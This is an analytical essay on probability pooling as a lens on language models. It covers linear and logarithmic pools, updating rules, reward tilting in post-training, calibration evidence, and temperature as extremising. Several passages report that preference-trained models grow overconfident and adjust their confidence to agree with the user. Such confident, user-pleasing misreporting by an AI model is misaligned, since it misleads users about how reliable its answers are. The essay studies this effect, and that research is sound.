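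The argument excludes more when there are several propositions. A logarithmic pool of the two writers who both gave Canberra 0.5 gives Canberra about 0.56 and each of the other cities 0.22, whereas every linear pool of their credences gives Canberra 0.5. Both writers expect the equally weighted linear pool, which gives Sydney and Melbourne 0.25 each, to be more accurate on the quadratic score than the logarithmic one.

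The premise about unanimity is the most doubtful. Pettigrew does not think a group should keep everything its members agree on. For example, all three scientists think 0.21 is the wrong credence, yet there seems to be nothing wrong with it as the group's credence. He defends the unanimity premise, which is narrower, by arguing that a group credence is the members' own summary of their views, to be judged only by them. If they all thought another summary would be better, they would not put this one forward.

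This defence works for summaries of a group's opinions but not for the group's combined knowledge, and Pettigrew's own example of two historians shows why. Each historian has found one of two documents that would together prove a controversial theory, and each thinks it very unlikely that the other document exists. Both therefore have a low credence in the theory and expect a low group credence to be more accurate than a high one, even though between them they have the proof. Pettigrew says that he is interested only in group credences as summaries of opinion, so his conclusion is compatible with Dietrich and List's. Linear pools suit a group that wants to report its opinions, or one whose members have already shared what they know.

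Even for summaries, the choice of pool depends on how one measures distance. Elkin and Pettigrew consider choosing the group credences whose total distance from the members' credences is smallest. Squared differences give the equally weighted linear pool, while a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured from the group's credences to each member's, gives the logarithmic pool. Members could reasonably prefer either measure.

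The theorem applies to a language model if read as a claim about predicting text. For any next-token distribution that is not a weighted average of the writers' distributions, some weighted average has a lower expected loss on every writer's text. But the argument's premise about unanimity concerns a summary that people put forward as their own, so the argument does not apply to a language model. The writers of a training text do not jointly put forward any summary, and the people who rely on a model usually want the right answer more than a summary acceptable to the writers.

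An argument that Pettigrew rejects fits language models better. Sarah Moss proposed in 2011 that a group should take a weighted average of its members' expectations of inaccuracy and choose the credences that minimize it. She proved that if the members all measure inaccuracy in the same way, the result is a linear pool. Pettigrew replies that this begs the question by assuming that one should average the members' judgements. The argument does seem a weak reason for a committee to use linear pooling. But training does average the loss over everybody's text, so Moss's calculation describes what happens in a base model, even if it doesn't justify the pooling.

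Linear pools are also the only pools that always respect unanimous preferences between actions when the members share the same goals, according to a result by Mongin (1995) that Elkin and Pettigrew report. When the members' goals differ, a linear pool can go against a preference they all share. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Jasper and Kamal are deciding whether to see *Ocean*, which is either a nature documentary or a heist film. Jasper likes documentaries and has a credence of 3/4 that *Ocean* is a documentary. Kamal likes heist films and has a credence of 3/4 that it is a heist film. Each values the film he likes at 3, the other at −5 and staying at home at 0, so both expect a value of 1 from going. Pooling their credences equally gives 1/2 for each kind of film, and by either man's values going is now worth −1. A single user who acts on a true pool of credences avoids this problem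 because they have only one set of goals. The writers want different things, so they have no guarantee that the pool would lead to choices they all prefer.

### Agreed independence

A linear pool can make two propositions dependent even when every writer in it considers them unrelated. Suppose writer A gives X and Y a credence of 0.9 each, writer B gives them 0.1 each, and both consider X and Y unrelated. A's credence in "X and Y" is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and B's is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The equally weighted pool gives X 0.5, Y 0.5 and "X and Y" 0.41, whereas independence would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Learning X therefore raises the pooled probability of Y from 0.5 to 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82.

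For two writers with weights w and 1 − w, the gap between the two figures is

w(1 − w)(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are A's credences in X and Y, and b₁ and b₂ are B's. Here it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. It vanishes only if one writer has all the weight or the writers agree about X or about Y. Critics regard this as a serious fault in linear pooling, since it discards something on which everyone agrees. Dietrich and List note that logarithmic and multiplicative pools can do the same, and they doubt that a pool should preserve independence that is merely accidental.

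Pettigrew replies that the members have not agreed on what the critics suppose. Suppose a coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, with both possibilities equally likely, and you know that the tosses do not influence each other. Your credence in heads on the second toss is 0.5, but it should rise to 0.82 if the first toss lands heads, because that is good evidence that the coin favours heads. Your credences therefore link the tosses even though you judge them independent. The figures are the same as in the pool of A and B, with the two possible biases in place of the two writers. Pettigrew concludes that a link between credences is not a judgement that two things are connected, so a pool that contains such a link has not overruled any of its members.

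In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler argue that people can lose money when linear pooling links events they consider independent. Suppose two forecasters both consider a coin toss independent of the weather. One gives rain 0.4 and heads 0.2, and the other gives them 0.55 and 0.6. Their equal pool gives "heads and rain" 0.205, but multiplying the pooled probabilities of heads (0.4) and rain (0.475) gives 0.19. If the forecasters adopt the pool but still treat the events as independent, they have two fair prices for the same bet. In Pettigrew's simplified version, a gambler could sell them a €100 ticket on "heads and rain" for €20.50 and buy it back for €19, leaving them €1.50 poorer whatever happened. Elkin and Wheeler's own version uses four tickets and produces an expected loss.

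Pettigrew denies that the forecasters are committed to the price of €19, because the pool does not treat heads and rain as independent. Elkin and Wheeler anticipate this answer and say that the forecasters should then be willing to pay a little to learn how the coin landed before forecasting the weather. The pool puts the chance of rain at about 0.51 after heads and 0.45 after tails, which is hard to accept if the coin is an ordinary one.

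Pettigrew's reply shows that the pool is consistent, but not that the link it creates between two events is always sensible. The link is sensible for his coin because both tosses depend on the same unknown bias. Elkin and Wheeler themselves describe a similar case, in which two people know that two urns have the same contents, but one is sure that each holds 99 red balls and one white, and the other that each holds 99 white and one red. Once they discover their disagreement, a ball drawn from the first urn is strong evidence about the second. Heads and rain don't depend on a shared unknown in this way, unless someone who is right about coins is more likely to be right about the weather. In 2024, Elkin and Pettigrew took the betting argument more seriously than Pettigrew had in 2016, calling the sure loss "a nontrivial concern".

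A group that wants to avoid the link can give up eventwise independence. Dietrich and List (2013) propose pooling the basic events first and letting the results constrain the probabilities of other events. A and B could pool X and Y to 0.5 each, keep their agreement that the two are unrelated, and get 0.25 for the probability that both occur.

A base model cannot avoid linking X and Y in this way, and for predicting text the link is correct. Suppose A and B each wrote half of the training text and assert things in proportion to their credences. A has credence 0.9 in both X and Y, B has credence 0.1 in both, and each treats X and Y as independent. If a passage asserts X, the probability that A wrote it is 0.9, so the probability that it goes on to assert Y rather than deny it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The assertion of X is evidence about who is writing, not about Y, so the link becomes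 a mistake if one reads the model's probability as a credence in Y. A user whose prompt denied X would get 0.18 for Y from the same model, without having supplied any information about Y.

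## How do context and further training change whose opinion counts?

In the pool of A and B, a prompt that asserts X changes the probability of Y only by shifting weight from B to A. A committee that pools its members' credences has to shift its weights by the same rule whenever it learns something. Otherwise, its new credences will not match its earlier credences conditional on what it learned. Post-training shifts the weights on the writers in a model's pool again and also changes what each writer would say.

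### Updating before or after pooling

On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns that E is true should replace their credence in H with their earlier credence in H given E, which is their earlier credence in "E and H" divided by their earlier credence in E. In a 1964 RAND memorandum, *Externally Bayesian Groups*, the statistician Albert Madansky introduced the requirement that a group's decisions look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. Dietrich and List call this requirement external Bayesianity. For pooled credences, they take it to mean that the group should reach the same result whether its members update on some information and then pool, or pool first and then update the pool on that information.

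Linear pools with fixed weights fail this requirement. Staffel (2014), in *Disagreement and Epistemic Utility-Based Compromise*, gives an example with two people, Alma and Berta, who have equal weights:

| | Alma | Berta | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and H | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.425 |
| E and not H | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| H given E | 0.417 | 0.75 | 0.607 |

If Alma and Berta pool their credences first and then learn E, their joint credence in H becomes 0.425 / 0.7 = 0.607. If they learn E first, Alma's credence in H becomes 0.417 and Berta's becomes 0.75, and the average is 0.583. Madansky proved that the two results can match only if one person has all the weight, the members agree on the probability of E, or they agree on the probability of H given E.

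This gives power to anyone who controls when the group hears the news. It also exposes the group to a series of bets, some before the news and some after, that together guarantee a loss. Staffel shows that Alma and Berta can't solve the problem by agreeing on an order in advance. Measured by the quadratic score, Alma expects updating first to be more accurate, while Berta expects pooling first to be. The sum of their expected losses is slightly lower for pooling first, at 0.0403 against 0.0414. But once they have both learned E, the same method favours averaging their new credences, so they would have a reason to abandon the plan.

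Logarithmic pools do meet the requirement. New information multiplies each member's probability for a possible world by the same factor L. In a logarithmic pool these factors combine to L raised to the power w₁ + … + wₙ, which equals L because the weights sum to 1, so updating the members and then pooling gives the same result as updating the pool directly. Genest, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proves that under certain technical conditions no other kind of pool does this. Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, considers the failure of linear pools to do so "a death penalty for the averaging rule" for anyone who accepts Bayesian updating.

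A linear pool can escape the penalty if its weights change. In 1968 Howard Raiffa gave the rule. If member i had weight wᵢ and a credence of Pᵢ(E) in what the group has now learned, the new weight is

vᵢ = wᵢPᵢ(E) / Σⱼ wⱼPⱼ(E)

Alma's weight falls to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.43 and Berta's rises to 0.57. Averaging their updated credences with these weights gives 0.607, the same as pooling first and then updating.

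### Ann and Nate

Raiffa's rule can change the weights sharply after a single outcome. In Pettigrew's version of a case from Staffel, Ann and Nate are polling experts who have been equally accurate over long careers, so each has a weight of 0.5. Ann has a credence of 0.8 in X and Nate has a credence of 0.2. When X turns out to be true, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If Ann now has a credence of 0.9 in Y and Nate has 0.1, the pooled credence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, whereas the old weights would have given 0.5.

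Staffel objects that one prediction should not give an expert four times the weight of an equally distinguished colleague. X may have little to do with the subject the group wants an opinion on. The rule also rewards an expert for being close to the truth, whether or not the expert had good reasons. If the evidence made X look unlikely, Nate's 0.2 may have been the more reasonable credence.

A group that wants both a linear pool and consistent updating has to accept the 0.74. If Ann and Nate both consider X and Y unrelated, their equally weighted linear pool assigned 0.5 to X and 0.37 to "X and Y" before the news. Its credence in Y given X was therefore already 0.37/0.5, or 0.74. An equally weighted logarithmic pool would assign 0.5 to Y both before and after the news.

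Pettigrew agrees that the shift is counterintuitive but gives two reasons not to worry. It is easy to reverse, since the weights return to 0.5 if the pair next learn something to which Nate gave 0.8 and Ann 0.2. Ordinary reasoning about chances also produces shifts this large. Suppose you know a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and it has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Your credence in each bias is 0.5. If the next toss lands heads, your credence in the 80% bias should jump to 0.8.

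The coin example is a good defence only because you know that one of the two biases is correct. Anyone who had allowed for a fair coin would be almost certain that the coin was fair after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, and one more toss would hardly matter. Ann and Nate's equal records likewise suggest that each is right about some things, but Raiffa's rule treats them as rival hypotheses, only one of which is true. So Staffel seems to be right about experts. The rule is appropriate when exactly one member of the pool is the right one, as when a text has a single author and the question is who wrote it.

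### A prompt is evidence about the writer

An ideal text predictor follows Raiffa's rule automatically. After a text x, the weight of writer i is wᵢ(x), the probability that i is the author. When another token y appears, the weight becomes

wᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ(x)Pᵢ(y | x) / Σⱼ wⱼ(x)Pⱼ(y | x)

The only difference is that Pᵢ(y | x) is the writer's probability of writing y, whereas the committee uses a member's credence in what it has learned.

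Suppose, using invented figures, that conspiracists wrote 1% of the text about the Moon landings, and that they complete "The Moon landings were" with "faked" 90% of the time, while everyone else does so 1% of the time. The pooled probability of "faked" is then about 0.02. Suppose the prompt also opens with "Wake up, people", which begins 2% of the conspiracists' texts but only 0.01% of other people's. The conspiracists' weight in the pool rises from 0.01 to 0.67, and the probability of "faked" rises to 0.61. The opening words contain no information about the Moon, and the calculation would be the same if the landings really had been faked.

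Examples in a prompt work similarly. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, considers a prompt with several solved examples of an unstated task. The predictor with the lowest expected loss averages the possible tasks' answers, weighting each task by its prior probability times the probability of the examples under that task. The order of the examples doesn't affect this predictor, but it can matter in real models, so they only approximate the ideal. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, apply the same formula to ways of answering a question. Including accurate answers in the prompt makes it more probable that the next answer comes from someone who answers accurately.

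A prompt can pick out a particular person without naming them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes an experiment in which harmless questions and answers about someone's life were enough to make a model adopt that person's character. In the paper's own experiments, adopting a character only partly changed what the network internally represented as true.

### Learning that something is true and learning that someone wrote it

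Suppose a reporter and a gossip columnist have equal weight in a pool. The reporter has a credence of 0.9 that a bank is insolvent, but she would write this with a probability of only 0.05, because she has no proof. The columnist has a credence of 0.3 and would write it with a probability of 0.6. If a committee of the two learns that the bank is insolvent, the reporter's weight rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If a text predictor instead receives a prompt containing that claim, the reporter's weight falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.6) ≈ 0.08.

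The members of the pool also respond differently to learning that the bank is insolvent than to writing that it is. If they learned it, both would revise their other opinions, for example about whether its customers will lose money. But people don't learn this by writing it. The predictor's next distribution describes how someone who has written the sentence would continue, and the columnist might continue with another rumour.

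A reader who wants to know about the bank should treat the sentence as evidence and ask how much more likely it would be to appear if it were true than if it were false. Dietrich describes this kind of updating for a group that has credences only about the weather and hears a radio forecast of rain. The group should multiply its probability for each kind of weather by the probability of that forecast in that weather, then rescale. Since forecasts are usually right, rain becomes more probable. But if the columnist prints this rumour as often about sound banks as about insolvent ones, the column should not change anyone's credence.

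The two kinds of learning are more similar when writers have seen what they describe and report it faithfully, because predicting what they will say then involves inferring what happened. For example, if a diary mentions wet shoes, an ideal predictor should make "rain" more probable later in the entry, because the writer's shoes probably got wet in the rain.

On the whole, prompted models seem to partly distinguish a fact from a report of it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares models trained on synthetic documents about one false fact with a model trained to accept any fact that carries a special tag in its prompt. On questions about causes and rough numerical estimates, the tagged facts worked nearly as well as the documents. But in practical tasks, the model given tagged facts was far more likely to mention that the information came from its prompt.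 It also stuck to the false facts less often when a question assumed the truth.

### What rewards do to a pool

Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict examples of good answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so this amounts to giving more weight to writers the developers have chosen. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more probable. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which we can assume for simplicity is the base model.

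Let p(y) be the base model's probability of an answer y, r(y) the reward, and b a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution q that maximizes

Σ q(y)r(y) − b Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. To find the best q, define

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = b ln(q*(y) / p(y)) + b ln Z. If one substitutes this into the quantity to be maximized, the terms with p cancel, leaving

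b ln Z − b Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / q*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on q. The remaining sum is the divergence of q from q*, which is lowest when the two are identical. The best distribution is therefore q*, the base model's distribution multiplied by exp(r/b) and rescaled.

Physicists call distributions of this form Boltzmann or Gibbs distributions. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived related results in 2005 and 2007, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered them. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence about which answers are best. Fan notes that developers use algorithms that only approximate this optimum.

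Suppose the base model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4, and raters give Canberra a reward of 1 and Sydney 0. With a penalty of b = 0.5, the reward multiplies Canberra's probability by exp(2), or 7.39, which gives 0.92 after rescaling. With a weaker penalty of b = 0.1, Canberra's probability rises above 0.9999. If the raters mistakenly rewarded Sydney instead, Canberra's probability would fall to 0.17 at b = 0.5.

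The result is still a mixture. If p = Σ wᵢPᵢ, let Zᵢ = Σ Pᵢ(y) exp(r(y)/b), where the sum runs over the possible answers. Then

q*(y) = Σ vᵢQᵢ(y), where vᵢ = wᵢZᵢ / Z and Qᵢ(y) = Pᵢ(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Zᵢ

The weights vᵢ follow Raiffa's rule, with Zᵢ in place of a member's credence in what the group learned. Writers whose answers earn high rewards gain weight. But training also changes each writer's distribution Pᵢ into Qᵢ, which puts more probability on highly rewarded answers than Pᵢ does.

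For example, suppose the 0.6 is the average of one writer at 0.9 and another at 0.3. With b = 0.5, the first writer's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.70, and the writers' probabilities of writing "Canberra" rise to 0.99 and 0.76. Their weighted average is 0.92, as before. No weighting of the original writers could give 0.92, because neither had a probability above 0.9. The tilted model is a mixture of altered writers who don't exist, so describing it as pooled opinion no longer identifies whose opinion it is.

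Treating the reward as an additional member of a multiplicative pool may be more informative. Rescaled to sum to 1, the values of exp(r/b) are 0.88 for Canberra and 0.12 for Sydney. Multiplying these by the base model's 0.6 and 0.4 and rescaling again gives 0.92 for Canberra. The base model averages the writers' opinions, and the reward then multiplies that average.

### Whose opinion enters through the reward

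In a linear pool, a small group of raters with 1% of the weight could change a probability by at most 0.01. Multiplication gives them much more power. If 99% of the text gives one answer and 1% gives another, giving the rare answer a reward 1 higher raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.996 at b = 0.1. The raters' only real limit is that they cannot add an answer that has zero probability under the base model.

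The reward usually comes from a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks whether answers are correct. Fan's formula is the same for both. The preference model brings in the opinions of the raters and of the developers who instruct them, while the checking program brings in the opinions of whoever decided what counts as correct. These are opinions about which answers are good, which can differ from opinions about what is true. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that found reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. Rewarding confidence makes confident answers more probable, including false ones.

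The user's opinion can also count. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that training on human preferences can make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user. It also repeats Kalai and colleagues' point that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. Always guessing therefore scores at least as well as admitting uncertainty, so a writer who often admits uncertainty would have less weight in the pooled opinion.

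Post-training can also lead a model to describe disagreement in its text instead of reflecting it in its probabilities. Lake and colleagues (2024), cited by Wagner and Abend, found that models trained on human preferences tend to gather the relevant information into a single answer, whereas a base model would give different positions in different samples. A model that always replies "most people think A, but some think B" may give this reply a probability near 1, so its probabilities no longer show how opinion is divided.

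### Evidence on spread and calibration

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five small open models before and after post-training on 22,267 factual questions. It measured confidence in an answer by the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, and the post-trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.018 to 0.262. Some of this increase came from a fall in accuracy from 55% to 46%.

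When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced one of these confident errors, the post-trained models repeated the false answer in 68% of cases. Asking a model the same question several times and looking for disagreement was a useful way to detect errors in base models, but hardly better than chance after post-training.

Part of the effect depends on the prompt. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors before post-training and 1,630 afterwards in the usual chat format, but 864 when the post-trained model received the same plain prompts as the base model. For LLaMA-3-8B, the figures were 18, 637 and 108. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the network are the main cause, but dropping the chat format removed about half of the increase for Mistral and 85% of it for LLaMA. This may be because the chat format is evidence about who is writing, and shifts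 the weight to a confident assistant.

The kind of post-training matters too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. This fits the mathematics, because the first two versions learned by predicting text, which rewards matching the proportions of different answers. In the same study, even base models became poorly calibrated when they reasoned before answering.

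Supervised fine-tuning can reverse this damage to calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained them in different ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average calibration error to 0.034, while more reinforcement learning left it at 0.135. The training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were right. Better calibration of this kind doesn't restore the proportions in which people gave different answers.

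### When models write the training text

Models now write much of the text on which developers train new models. *Know When You're Wrong* shows one reason. Fine-tuning Qwen on the original solutions to a set of school mathematics problems lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning it on only the correct solutions it had written itself raised its accuracy to 94.6%.

Training a new model on an earlier model's text can give the earlier model's raters influence over the new one, even before the new one's own post-training begins. Suppose human writers favor Canberra at a rate of 0.6, the post-trained model gives it 0.92, and each supplies half of the next model's training text. The next base model then gives Canberra 0.76, though nothing in the text marks the raters' contribution. If the earlier model had reproduced its writers' proportions exactly, adding its text would have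 left the figure at 0.6.

Selecting answers has the same effect as a reward. If developers keep an answer y with probability a(y), the answers they keep follow a distribution proportional to p(y)a(y), which is the tilted distribution with a(y) in place of exp(r(y)/b). A model trained to predict these answers therefore learns a tilted pool, even though its own training involves no rewards.

Training on model-written text can also narrow the pool. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reports this for models that learn from demonstrations sampled from themselves. One way to lose variety is to draw too few samples. If 1% of writers give a certain answer and a model that matches them produces 50 samples, there is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of them contains the answer. If a model were trained only on those samples, nothing in the training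 data would lead it to give the answer any probability, and rewards could not restore it, because they only multiply the probability an answer already has.

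## Can the pool be more accurate than the writers in it?

A linear pool of credences is always at least as accurate as its members are on average. On a single yes-or-no question it cannot beat its best member, but over many questions it can beat all of them. This is most likely when the members make different mistakes, but people who read and copy each other often make the same ones.

### The average and its members

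On the quadratic score, which squares a credence's distance from the truth, the three writers with credences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that Canberra is the capital of Australia get penalties of 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their equally weighted pool, 0.6, gets only 0.16. If Canberra were not the capital, the average penalty would be 0.42 and the pool's would be 0.36. The pool is better by 0.06 either way. In general,

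Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − y)² = (p − y)² + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)²

where pᵢ is member i's credence, p is the pool, and y is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The last sum measures how much the members disagree. It is never negative, so the pool's penalty is never higher than the average penalty. Pettigrew's argument for linear pooling concerned the accuracy that members expect, whereas this result holds whatever the truth turns out to be. A similar inequality holds for any convex measure, meaning one on which the penalty for an average never exceeds the average of the penalties. The loss that developers use to train language models is convex.

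According to critics cited in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven 2026), the equation cannot show that more disagreement makes a group more accurate, because its three quantities do not vary independently. Adding a badly mistaken member increases the disagreement, but it also increases the average penalty. In one set of forecasting data that Douven mentions, a greater spread of estimates went together with larger group errors.

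The pool of the three writers is still much less accurate than the first writer, whose penalty was 0.01. On a single yes-or-no question, the pool lies between the lowest and highest credences, so some member is always at least as close to the truth. Over several questions, though, the closest member can change. Suppose two claims are both true, and one writer gives them 0.9 and 0.3 while another gives them 0.3 and 0.9. Each writer has an average penalty of 0.25. The pooled credence is 0.6 for both claims, so its average penalty is only 0.16.

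This advantage disappears if a model draws its answers at random from the pool. Each of the two writers gives the true answer with an average probability of 0.6, and so does the pool. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if every expert has the same weight on every question, answers drawn from the average of the experts are never better overall than the best expert's answers.

### Why the average is too cautious

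Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are too far from 0 and 1.

A short calculation shows why. Let E stand for the average over all the occasions on which the members make forecasts. If member i is calibrated, then E[pᵢy] = E[pᵢ²], because on the occasions when pᵢ has some value, y has that same value on average. Taking the weighted sum over the members, and splitting it as in the earlier equation, gives

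E[py] = Σ wᵢE[pᵢ²] = E[p²] + Σ wᵢE[(pᵢ − p)²]

If the pool were calibrated, E[py] would equal E[p²], so the last sum would be zero, which happens only if all the members with positive weight always agree. Otherwise E[py] exceeds E[p²]. The frequency of events then tends to rise faster than the pool's probability does, so the pool's high probabilities are on the whole too low and its low ones too high.

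Suppose that half of a large set of claims are true, and that two people each get a clue about every claim. Each clue is right 80% of the time, and the two people's clues err independently. Both people start with a credence of 0.5 in each claim and move to 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the clue, so both are calibrated.

| Their credences | Share of claims | Linear pool | Share of these claims that are true |
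|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 34% | 0.8 | 94% |
| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 32% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both 0.2 | 34% | 0.2 | 6% |

Both clues favor a claim with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if it is true and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is false, so the 94% is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04). On the quadratic score, the average penalty is 0.160 for each person, 0.131 for the pool, and 0.118 for somebody who combines the clues correctly. The pool is therefore more accurate than either person, even though each person is calibrated and the pool is not, but it doesn't make full use of the information in their clues.

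Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, gives a formula for combining the clues. If n people start from a shared prior credence p(H) in each hypothesis H, and their private evidence is independent given the truth, the group's credence should be proportional to

π₁(H) × π₂(H) × … × πₙ(H) / p(H)ⁿ⁻¹

where πᵢ(H) is person i's credence after seeing the evidence. Nobody has to describe their evidence, since it affects the result only through how far each person moved from the prior. Two people at 0.8 who started at 0.5 should therefore pool to 0.94. If they started at 0.8, they have learned nothing on balance and should stay there. If they started at 0.9, each has found evidence against the hypothesis, and together they should fall to 0.64. A linear pool gives 0.8 in all three cases because it ignores where people started. Dietrich adds that people who all have the same information have good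 reason to keep the credence they share.

### Extremising and temperature

Forecasters often correct an average by moving it away from 0.5, which they call extremising. One simple way is to replace a pooled probability p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, a pool of 0.8 becomes 0.94. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, survey research on this method. One reason to extremise is that forecasters may each have information that the others lack. Another is that probabilities cannot go above 1 or below 0, so errors in estimating a probability near either end tend to push it towards the middle. The right amount of extremising depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

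Lowering a language model's temperature is the same operation. Dividing every score by a temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and the only other answer 0.2, then at a temperature of 0.5 it will produce the first answer with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94.

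A credence of 0.94 happens to be right for the two people with independent clues. If they had both got their 0.8 from the same newspaper article, the right credence would still be 0.8, and the lower temperature would make the model overconfident. If ten people had independently moved from 0.5 to 0.8, even 0.94 would be far too low. When people's credences differ, squaring the odds of the average is only an approximation. Independent evidence that takes one person from 0.5 to 0.9 and another from 0.5 to 0.6 supports 0.93, but squaring the odds of their average, 0.75, gives 0.90. The temperature is also usually the same for all questions, although the amount of independent evidence varies.

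The appropriate correction is even less clear when writers state their best guesses, as they usually do. Suppose a question has two answers, initially equally likely, and 80 of 100 writers choose the first, giving it a text share of 0.8. If each writer is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the odds in favor of the first answer are (0.6 / 0.4)⁶⁰, or about 37 billion to one. If instead the 80 copied their answer from one person and the 20 copied theirs from another equally reliable person, the text share is still 0.8, but the odds are even.

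As the temperature approaches 0, the model always gives the most probable answer, as if the writers had voted and the most popular answer had won. A similar procedure is to sample many answers from a model and take the most common one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of samples grows, this procedure settles on the more probable of two answers, even if that answer is wrong.

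### Truthful answers as a weighted vote

Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2024 that language models often arrive at true answers by something like a weighted vote. Evans argued that when a model answers a question immediately, it is usually repeating an answer that people gave in its training text, without having assessed the evidence. Texts count for more if they are relevant to the question or resemble the sources of truthful answers in post-training. Evans pointed out that people do something similar when they state Fermat's Last Theorem without having read the proof.

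Evans illustrated this with a simplified picture, based on a suggestion by Andrew Trask, in which the model has memorised its training documents and continues a prompt by taking a vote among their passages. Passages more similar to the prompt get more weight. DeepMind's RETRO, a language model that looks up similar documents before predicting the next words, partly works like this. Evans noted that RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3 despite having 25 times fewer parameters.

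The account fits the mathematics of pooling quite well. The prompt gives more weight to writers who are likely to have written such a text, post-training shifts weight towards accurate writers, and a low temperature turns the average into a vote. A model could then be more accurate than most of its writers without understanding why its answers are true.

Evans offered these ideas as quick takes, some of them speculative, and presented no new experiments. He also said that the voting picture is inaccurate as it stands, because models can answer elementary mathematics questions they have never seen, even without writing out any reasoning. The account also needs a way to measure similarity between passages. It becomes circular if that takes a model as capable as the one in question, so Evans proposed using a simpler one. Voting also doesn't help if nearly all the writers have the same bias.

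### Chess players and their successors

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used chess to test the idea of an implicit vote. They trained small language models, each with about 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in records of games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models were never given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

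Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms all its sources. Their chess models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, which nearly always selects the most probable move. At a temperature of 1, the models did not outperform the players they had learned from.

The improvement came mostly from a few important moves. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, each blunder has a low probability in the pool, and a low temperature removes it.

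The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because better players vary less in their moves. In support, they found less variety in the stronger players' games, although they could measure it only in positions that occurred often.

These results do not show that the benefit came from combining different people. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a low temperature can improve on a single expert who sometimes chooses at random. A player rated 1000 who played the same position many times might blunder in only some of the games, so taking that player's most common move would help too. Both effects were probably present. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

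In 2025, Abreu and colleagues described removing errors as one of three ways a model can surpass its sources. They trained GPT-2 on 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only 20% of the facts about a fictional world right. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. Because the experts' errors were random, the correct answer to a question tended to appear more often than any single wrong one.

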